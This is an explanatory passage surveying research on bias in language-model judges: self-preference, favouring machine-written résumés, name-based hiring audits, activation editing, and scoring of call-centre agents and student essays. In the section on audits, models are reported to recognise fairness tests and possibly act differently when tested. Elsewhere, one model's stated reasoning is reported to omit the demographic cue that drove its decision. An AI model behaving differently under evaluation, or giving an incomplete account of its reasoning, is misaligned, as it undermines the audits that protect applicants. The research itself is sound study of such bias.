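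Larger instruction-tuned models matched people's ratings better overall, but across the 23 models, size had almost no correlation with the effect of the instruction (0.016). Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models differed, which suggests that the later training is a source of the problem. That training usually has several stages, and the comparison does not show which is responsible. Occhipinti and colleagues advise developers who need a group's opinions to recruit annotators from that group.

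## Evaluators that favour machine-written text or their own output

LLM judges often grade text that a language model wrote, sometimes the same model that does the grading. If a judge gives this text higher marks than equally good text from another source, the irrelevant attribute $Z$ is the text's origin. This favouritism usually arises by accident, but an attacker can also train a judge to favour one developer's output.

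Studies of "self-preference" have covered three effects. A judge may favour its own output, favour machine-written text in general, or react to a label that names the author, even a false one. If an employer screened résumés with GPT-4o, a preference for its own output would help applicants who wrote with GPT-4o. A general preference for machine-written text would also help those who used a rival model. A reaction to labels would matter only if the résumés disclosed which tools the applicants had used.

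### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models favour their own text because they can recognise it. Recognition here means only the ability to tell the texts apart, not a sense of self. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by people and the other models, and separately judged which summary was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

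Self-preference can be detected without human ratings. If two models correctly judge the same pairs of summaries, one written by each model, the rates at which they prefer their own must add up to 1. The actual rates added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pairing overrated its own summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognition, the more it preferred its own summaries. They acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation. Training a model to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote may simply teach it to pick the same summary when asked which is better.

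Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or fragments of words) $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

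A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens to which the model gave a high probability.

One study used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two chatbots. Four of six small open models used as judges favoured low-perplexity answers (text the model can predict easily) more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether the answer was the judge's own made no clear difference. This suggests that a judge can favour its own text without recognising it.

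Familiarity does not fully explain self-preference, however. One of the four models, a 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, favoured familiar answers but underrated its own. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study, but the researchers could not obtain the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexities.

### Better answers and harder questions

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs and picks its own 80 times. If its answers are better in 80 pairs, every choice may be correct. If they are better in only 50, at least 30 choices are wrong. The win rate is 80% in both cases, so it cannot show bias without a separate measure of quality.

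Wataoka and colleagues used people's votes as that measure. They compared how often the judge agrees with people who prefer its answer and with people who prefer the other answer:

$$\text{Bias}=P(\text{picks own}\mid\text{people prefer own})-P(\text{picks other}\mid\text{people prefer other}).$$

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, which gives a bias score of 0.52. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and some of the votes against it may have been mistakes. If GPT-4's answer were better every time, a perfect judge would always choose it and get the maximum bias score of 1.

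Even with a reliable answer key, a judge's mistakes can look like favouritism, because a model that got a maths question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer. Suppose the judge in the earlier example guesses in the 20 pairs where its own answer is worse, and picks its own answer in 10 of them. It would have guessed in the same way if someone else had written the wrong answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. For each question, they took the probability that the judge prefers its own inferior answer to a better one, and subtracted the probability that it prefers the replacement to the same better answer:

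$$\text{excess}=P(\text{own}\succ\text{better})-P(\text{replacement}\succ\text{better}).$$

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, uncertainty about the answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant with the control. The table shows some of them.

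| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

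The last row comes from a repeat of Panickssery's experiment in which GPT-5 decided which summaries were better. GPT-4 chose its own weaker summaries less often than it chose other models' weaker summaries.

Negative results offset positive ones in the 10.4% figure, so it does not describe every judge. On a set of maths problems, the control reduced self-preference by 99% on average, but Qwen2.5 72B still had an excess of 20 points, measured on only 20 questions. Larger models generally kept more of their self-preference. The control also cannot detect a general preference for machine-written text, because a language model wrote the replacement answer too.

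### A taste that models share

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for this general preference. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote alternative versions. The same models were then asked to recommend a product, paper or film by choosing between the human and machine versions, and they judged each pair in both orders.

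Machine-written text might be better, so 13 research assistants chose between the same options as the models, without knowing who had written what. Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the extent to which the models prefer machine-written text more than people do. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the machine version.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
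|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The evidence is strongest for products, where people mostly preferred the human descriptions and the models preferred the machine-written ones. It is weakest for films, where the models wrote their summaries from only a title and year, so the two versions could describe different parts of the plot. Only six people judged each type of item.

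Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the texts did not name their authors, so the models may have reacted to style rather than identity. Yu also suggested that the machine-written texts might be more polished, especially than amateur writing, and that preferring effective communication need not be prejudice.

In their *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered that professionals typically write product descriptions and abstracts, and that the comparison with people was meant to account for differences in quality. They accepted that the cause may be a stylistic "halo effect", in which machine-like prose makes the product seem better. They still consider this an error, because the style of a description is not evidence that the product is good. Their argument is persuasive for products, but it would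 not resolve the question for a writing test, where style may be part of $Q$.

The experiment can also show whether each model prefers its own writing to that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data by arranging the results in tables with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. If $y_{ij}$ is how often judge $j$ chose writer $i$'s text over the human version, then

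$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the general appeal of writer $i$'s text, $b_j$ is judge $j$'s general tendency to favour machine-written text and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures how much a model favours its own text beyond what $a_i$ and $b_j$ account for.

For products, the models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the gap between these rates was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). To check whether chance could explain the gap, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's own model in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the gap was at least as large as the observed one. By contrast, all five judges chose GPT-4's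 product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

A five-point premium would have had a 97% chance of showing up in the data, but a smaller one is still possible. The result also applies only to these five models, all from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this as a competing interest, but the data are public.

The order of the texts can obscure an evaluator's preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, but the figure rose to 83% after excluding pairs in which it picked the same position in both orders. In the cases Żatuchin could check, this order effect did not create or hide an extra preference for a model's own text, because on average position decided about as many choices when a model judged its own text as when it judged another model's.

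### Related models and panels of judges

Some judges may favour models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested this with judges that never scored their own output, and a shared family raised results by 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to Żatuchin's review of the field. Laurito's data contain only one such pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and show no sign of the effect. In an experiment from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), also described in the review, rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so style probably causes much of it.

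Developers can also combine several judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge their own and one another's answers. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the average judge did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. The researchers trained a small neural network to move each judge's ratings towards the consensus. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

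A panel of judges can cancel out preferences that differ between them, but if every judge favours machine-written text, so will the consensus. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### When the taste does not appear

Balog, Metzler and Qin of Google DeepMind found no strong preference for machine-written text in web search. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), they had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 pairs of search queries and passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded how relevant each original and rewritten passage was to its query. The rewritten passages did not receive higher grades overall, and slightly more of them received low grades.

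This does not contradict Laurito's results, because the tasks differ. Gemini graded one passage at a time for whether it answered a query, and rewriting a passage should not change whether it does. Laurito's models had to choose between two descriptions of the same item, so they had little besides the writing to judge by. The search study also used only one combination of writer and judge.

It did find a strong bias towards search systems that use language models to rank passages. It compared these systems with an ideal ranking based on human relevance labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 under the human labels, and a ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the ranker scored higher than the ideal ranking, with 0.947 against 0.864.

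The passages came from the same collection, so writing style cannot easily explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that the ranker and the judge both estimate relevance and make similar mistakes. Errors in the human labels may also have contributed, since the ideal ranking depends on those labels.

### Labels that name the author

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the experiment. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated the 300 selections for qualities such as originality and coherence.

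Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores were excluded. There was also no significant self-preference in an alternative analysis that kept all ten judges.

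The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label was true half the time. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. Compared with their ratings without labels, most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

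Labels also affected ratings of full research proposals, though less strongly. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

These experiments did not include a label for human authors. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges favoured text labelled as a person's work over text labelled as a language model's. A judge may therefore favour machine-like prose when it is unlabelled, yet give the same text a lower score if the writer discloses using a language model. Removing labels prevents this penalty for disclosure but does not remove the preference for machine-like prose.

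### From favoured text to favoured applicants

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied these preferences in résumé screening. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, write new versions. The models then acted as screeners and compared the versions.

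The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across major models after controlling for content quality. Models were less consistent in preferring their own résumés to those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 69% over Llama's and by 28% over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own. For at least those two, a general preference for machine-written text fits the results better than a preference for their own output.

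The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The selection-rate ratio for applicants with human-written résumés was therefore between 0.63 and 0.81. The disadvantage was greatest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

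Some of this advantage might exist with human recruiters too. Xu, Li and Jiang cite research by Wiles and colleagues, which found that résumé-writing help improved the writing and increased hiring. By Laurito's definition, only the part of the advantage that exceeds people's preference would count as bias.

Unfairness to individuals becomes unfairness between groups if some groups use the favoured tools more than others. Suppose a share $u$ of a group uses a favoured model, and the pass rate is $p_1$ for users and $p_0$ for everyone else. The group's overall pass rate is $u\,p_1+(1-u)\,p_0$, and the gap between groups A and B is

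$$(u_A-u_B)(p_1-p_0).$$

Consider two equally qualified groups, where 60% of group A but only 30% of group B use the model to write their résumés. If 30% of users and 20% of non-users pass, then 26% of A and 23% of B pass. A name-swap test would miss this difference, just as it would miss a penalty for employment gaps. To detect the difference, an auditor would have to vary how the résumé was produced and keep the applicant's qualifications the same.

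Laurito and colleagues call the cost of access to a good language model a "gate tax" on people who want fair treatment. Those who cannot pay lose opportunities, and those who can must spend money to avoid a penalty that should not exist. If the number of interviews is fixed and everyone buys access, everyone has paid but nobody gains an advantage. Laurito and colleagues also raise the possibility that models penalise some human writing because it contains signs of a marginalised identity, such as race or class. Their data cannot show whether this happens. If it does, the penalty could fall most heavily on people with the least access to the tools.

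Xu, Li and Jiang tried two remedies: instructing the screener to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance, and combining the screener's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. These measures reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%, depending on the model.

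## Automated scoring of job applicants, workers and students

Employers and schools use automated evaluators to help decide who gets an interview, a good appraisal or a high mark. Researchers usually test hiring systems with a correspondence audit, a counterfactual test that economists first used on human employers. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in an identity cue, usually the applicant's name.

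In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment with employers in Boston and Chicago, the 50% callback advantage for White names was about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters published a larger experiment in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. More recent audits test language models instead of employers.

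### Opposite findings about race

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn résumés and job descriptions into vectors and rank candidates by how similar the two are. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the comparisons, and female-associated names in only 11.1%. These percentages don't show how large the advantage was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which reanalyses the data, notes that the original results were averages by model or occupation. Such averages can hide a severe disadvantage in a particular job.

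Two years later, a larger audit of a different kind of system found mostly the reverse. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied Kline's design to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

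If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White candidate got a "yes", $c$ the number in which only the Black candidate did, and $N$ the number of pairs, the gap in percentage points is

$$\Delta=100\times\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 2.1 points in favour of White names, somewhat larger than the gap Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The table shows how the gap changed within two families of models.

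| Model | Released | Names favoured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | White | 2.12 points |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Black | 0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | neither | 0.14 points (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Black | 3.01 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | neither | 0.16 points (not significant) |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results (for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.8 points.

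Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the audit can't establish that models of that period generally favoured White applicants. Wilson and Caliskan's results can't establish this either, because they are based on similarity scores from embedding models rather than yes-or-no decisions.

The net gap also understates how often a name changes the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the White candidate, so most of them cancel out in the average. Some were probably reactions to particular names rather than to race.

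Gaps of this size would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule. If 53% of one group and 50% of another pass, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.94. But a screener that handles hundreds of thousands of applications would still turn away thousands of people because of their names.

Other audits also found bias in different directions. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 361,000 résumés, and the models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes an audit of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in which women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than White men. The auditors first compared selection rates among real applicants, but the results were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Matched applications allow a more precise comparison because the applicants'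 qualifications don't differ.

### Have developers over-corrected?

Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced discrimination in its training text, that later training to make models safer and fairer overcorrected, and that newer methods have brought some models close to neutral. The only model that favoured White names was also the only one that favoured men, which fits this explanation.

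If the cause lies in how developers train models, the preference for female names should appear outside American hiring too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and instructions in Japanese. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and was not significant in Llama 3.3 70B.

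These studies compare finished models, which differ in data, size and training all at once, so none isolates the training stage that would have caused the over-correction. A direct test would be to score the same résumés with one model before and after each stage.

Over-correction also can't be the full explanation, because men still get better results on other measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that varied gender and ethnic group. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert.

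Besides having different names, the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. A salary estimate may also be a prediction of what employers pay, so a higher estimate for men could reflect a real pay gap rather than a judgment that men deserve more. An applicant with a lower estimate would still lose money if an employer used it to set an offer.

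### Order, ties and audits that models recognise

How an auditor asks a model to evaluate candidates can affect the result as much as a candidate's race does. In Lukk (2026), models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If question format usually matters this much, it could explain many of the conflicting results in hiring audits.

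Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026). They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3. Each model rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four people at a time. The reversal did not appear. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between White people and another group showed a significant difference. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.05 points higher than White names, about half of Lukk's figure, and the rates of "yes" decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points.

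The order of the candidates had a larger measured effect than their demographics, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the rankings, being listed first was worth 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect.

Ties can make an audit uninformative. The models ranked the four candidates equal every time when they differed only in having names from different racial groups. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. An auditor could forbid ties, but a model that rates the candidates equally would then have to order them arbitrarily. If it tends to put the first-listed candidate on top, and the auditor lists White names first more often, the result will look like racial bias.

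When asked to explain the request's purpose in their own words, the models described comparisons of identical profiles as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model might behave differently when it recognises a test, so Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of theirs. They gave the four candidates different qualifications and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. In these tests, the models produced no ties and mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time.

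Even this measurement depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they offered a list of possible purposes, the models classified 70% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests. But the models also classified 74% of rankings with no demographic contrast as fairness tests, so the list itself had prompted the answer.

A finding of no bias is informative only if the audit could have detected bias. The researchers checked this by adding known biases to the medical rankings. They measured an added bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish biases of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Another check exposed a mistake in their design. Rewording the instructions seemed to change the difference between Black and White candidates by 0.32 points, because they had assigned the two groups different applications. When both groups had the same applications, the change was 0.01.

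Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that a sound audit needs several question formats, a planted bias, and a check that every subsample gives each group the same applications. The results of *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) suggest that an audit should also include a copy of each résumé with no name. A model labelled Gemini-fast scored an underqualified candidate's résumé lower with a name from any of the three racial groups tested than with no name. Comparing only named résumés would not reveal that penalty.

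An audit should also change the qualifications and check that the scores change, since a screener that gives everyone the same score would pass any test that changes only the names. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did this with 210 résumés, 14 jobs and four language models. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. The researchers found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste, but the order of two résumés significantly affected which one the models chose.

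### Realistic instructions bring the gap back

Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, but an employer's prompt may describe the company and its hiring policy. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such details can greatly affect bias. They gave models real résumés from information technology and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

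Adding details from Meta raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

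Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the gap under Meta's description, but the gap returned when the models were also instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the demographic cue and found that its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Removing names would not have solved the problem either, because the models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Hoffstedde and colleagues report that hiding the name removed nearly all of the gender effect in their Japanese study. But they had varied only the name, so hiding it made the two versions identical. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the redacted requests.

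Karvonen and Marks instead edited the models' activations. They ran a separate set of invented scenarios through each model and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's, and scaling the result, gives a direction $u$ of length 1 that represents race or gender. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

$$m=\tfrac12\big(\bar r_1\cdot u+\bar r_2\cdot u\big),$$

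where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the two averages. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v'=v-\big(v\cdot u-m\big)u.$$

Suppose the averages along $u$ are 4 for one group and 2 for the other. Activations at 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to the midpoint, 3, and everything at right angles to $u$ would stay the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for repairing word embeddings was similar, but it moved words to zero instead of to the midpoint. When Karvonen and Marks tried moving activations to zero, the Gemma 3 models stopped giving valid answers.

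The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college cue, although the researchers had derived the directions from scenarios that didn't mention colleges. This partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's objection to Bolukbasi's method, that indirect traces of a group survive the repair. Some traces may remain, but they had little effect on these decisions.

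The method lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points out of 100 for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It covers only bias between Black and White people and between men and women, and it works only on models whose activations the employer can access.

### Dialect as the cue

Many evaluators see how a person writes but not their name or college. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 texts in African American English (AAE) and mainstream American English, then asked about the people who wrote them. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs than mainstream speakers. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of mainstream speakers. When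 they had to choose between life imprisonment and death for murder, they chose death for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of mainstream speakers.

The same models could describe Black people favourably when a prompt named the group, so a name-based audit may miss a model's bias against AAE. The models are old and the trials were artificial, but none of the name audits of newer models tested dialect, so they don't show that this bias has gone.

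### Scoring workers' calls

Call centres traditionally review less than 5% of calls by hand. A language model can review all of them, answering questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer, and the results can affect pay and promotion. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed one feature of a transcript at a time and measured how often the yes-or-no verdict changed. For a feature with two versions, and in the notation of the hiring audit, this flip rate is

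$$\frac{b+c}{N}.$$

The average flip rate ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least consistent. Only four of the 13 features concerned the agent's identity (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability), while others included politeness, formality and the agent's record, so these figures do not measure demographic bias alone. A flip rate also counts changes in both directions, so it can be high even when no group does worse overall. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a flip rate of 5.8% for race and a net gap of 2.1 points. Some verdicts might also change if a model scored the same transcript twice, and the rate of such changes is the natural baseline for the flip rate.

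Information about past performance had the strongest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. An agent's earlier scores are irrelevant to whether she greeted a particular customer. If those scores were biased, a judge that relies on them will repeat that bias in the new appraisal, even if her name does not affect its scoring.

Swapping a name associated with one ethnicity for a name associated with another moved the models' stated confidence by about 5 points out of 100 on average. Adding linguistic cues, such as a few Spanish words for a Hispanic agent, doubled the shift. Part of the difference may be because the added words changed more of the transcript than a name swap did.

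Larger models were generally more consistent, but the most accurate models were not necessarily the fairest. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

### Audits that the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools used for employment decisions. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and provides for conformity assessments (checks that a system meets the Act's requirements) and continued monitoring.

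Applicants in the United States can also sue under older discrimination laws. According to Gao, Jiang and Yan, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a supplier of screening software, must face a class action. The claimants allege that Workday's algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge has not decided whether the allegations are true.

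### First languages and essay scores

Fairness is harder to test in essay scoring than in hiring, because researchers cannot change a writer's first language and leave the essay otherwise the same. They instead compare the program's scores with human scores. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, using a version of Gemma 3 27B that he had trained on 480 scored essays. The TOEFL essays were from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages.

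Human raters scored the essays on a five-point scale, but the public data include only three bands (low, medium and high). The model's band matched the raters' band for 78% of essays. Gayed then compared the model's exact scores for speakers of different languages within each band. The last column of the table shows each group's average difference in score from the other essays in the same band, in standard deviations.

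| First language | Correct band, all essays | Correct, medium essays | Correct, high essays | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Korean | 79.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |

The model placed nearly half of the best essays by Japanese speakers in too low a band, compared with 14% of the best essays by German speakers. It also moved 51% of low-rated essays by speakers of European languages up to medium, but only 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. A check for equal overall accuracy would find almost nothing wrong, because overall accuracy was only slightly higher for Japanese speakers than for German speakers.

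Gayed ruled out the number of training essays from each group as the cause of the score differences. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers, 56 and 52, yet the model scored one group below the average for its bands and the other above it. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and also received below-average scores.

The result may not be bias, because the bands are wide. The high band includes both essays that deserve a 4 and essays that deserve a 5. German speakers had 61% of their essays in the high band, against 17% for Japanese speakers, so more of their high essays may have deserved a 5. A fair scorer would then give them higher scores within the band. Alternatively, the model may reward sentence structures or ways of organising an argument that are typical of European languages. The raters' original scores could help decide between these explanations, but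 they are not in the public data.

### Strong answers in a learner's English

The case for ignoring language is clearer in a science test, since the marks are for scientific knowledge. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied short answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California's state science test. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. About 14% of the answers came from students still learning English, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of those answers got the top score.

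A scoring program trained on such data sees very few good answers in learners' English. Training minimises the average loss over all answers, which is

$$\frac{n_L}{n}\hat R_L+\frac{n_O}{n}\hat R_O,$$

where $n$ is the total number of answers, $n_L$ and $n_O$ are the numbers from learners and from other students, and $\hat R_L$ and $\hat R_O$ are the average losses for each group. Answers that make up less than 1% of the data hardly affect this sum. The program may therefore come to treat fluent English as a sign of a good answer.

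The researchers measured whether the program widened the gap in top scores that already existed in the human marks. The change in the gap equals

$$(\text{FP}_O-\text{FP}_L)+(\text{FN}_L-\text{FN}_O),$$

where FP is the share of a group's answers that the program wrongly raises to the top score and FN the share that it wrongly lowers from it. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1% of the available data for each of five questions, to imitate a question with few answers. The gap grew by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of its original size.

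The proposed remedy, BRIDGE, generates the missing examples. GPT-4o takes the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a fluent student and rewrites it in the style of a real answer by a language learner. A second program discards results that don't look like a student's work. The table shows how much the gap grew on average across the five questions after adding 20 examples to each question's training data.

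| Examples added | Average growth in the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 points |
| Copies of learners' top answers | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4o's paraphrases of learners' top answers | 1.3 points |
| Other real top answers by learners | 0.9 points |
| BRIDGE | 0.7 points |

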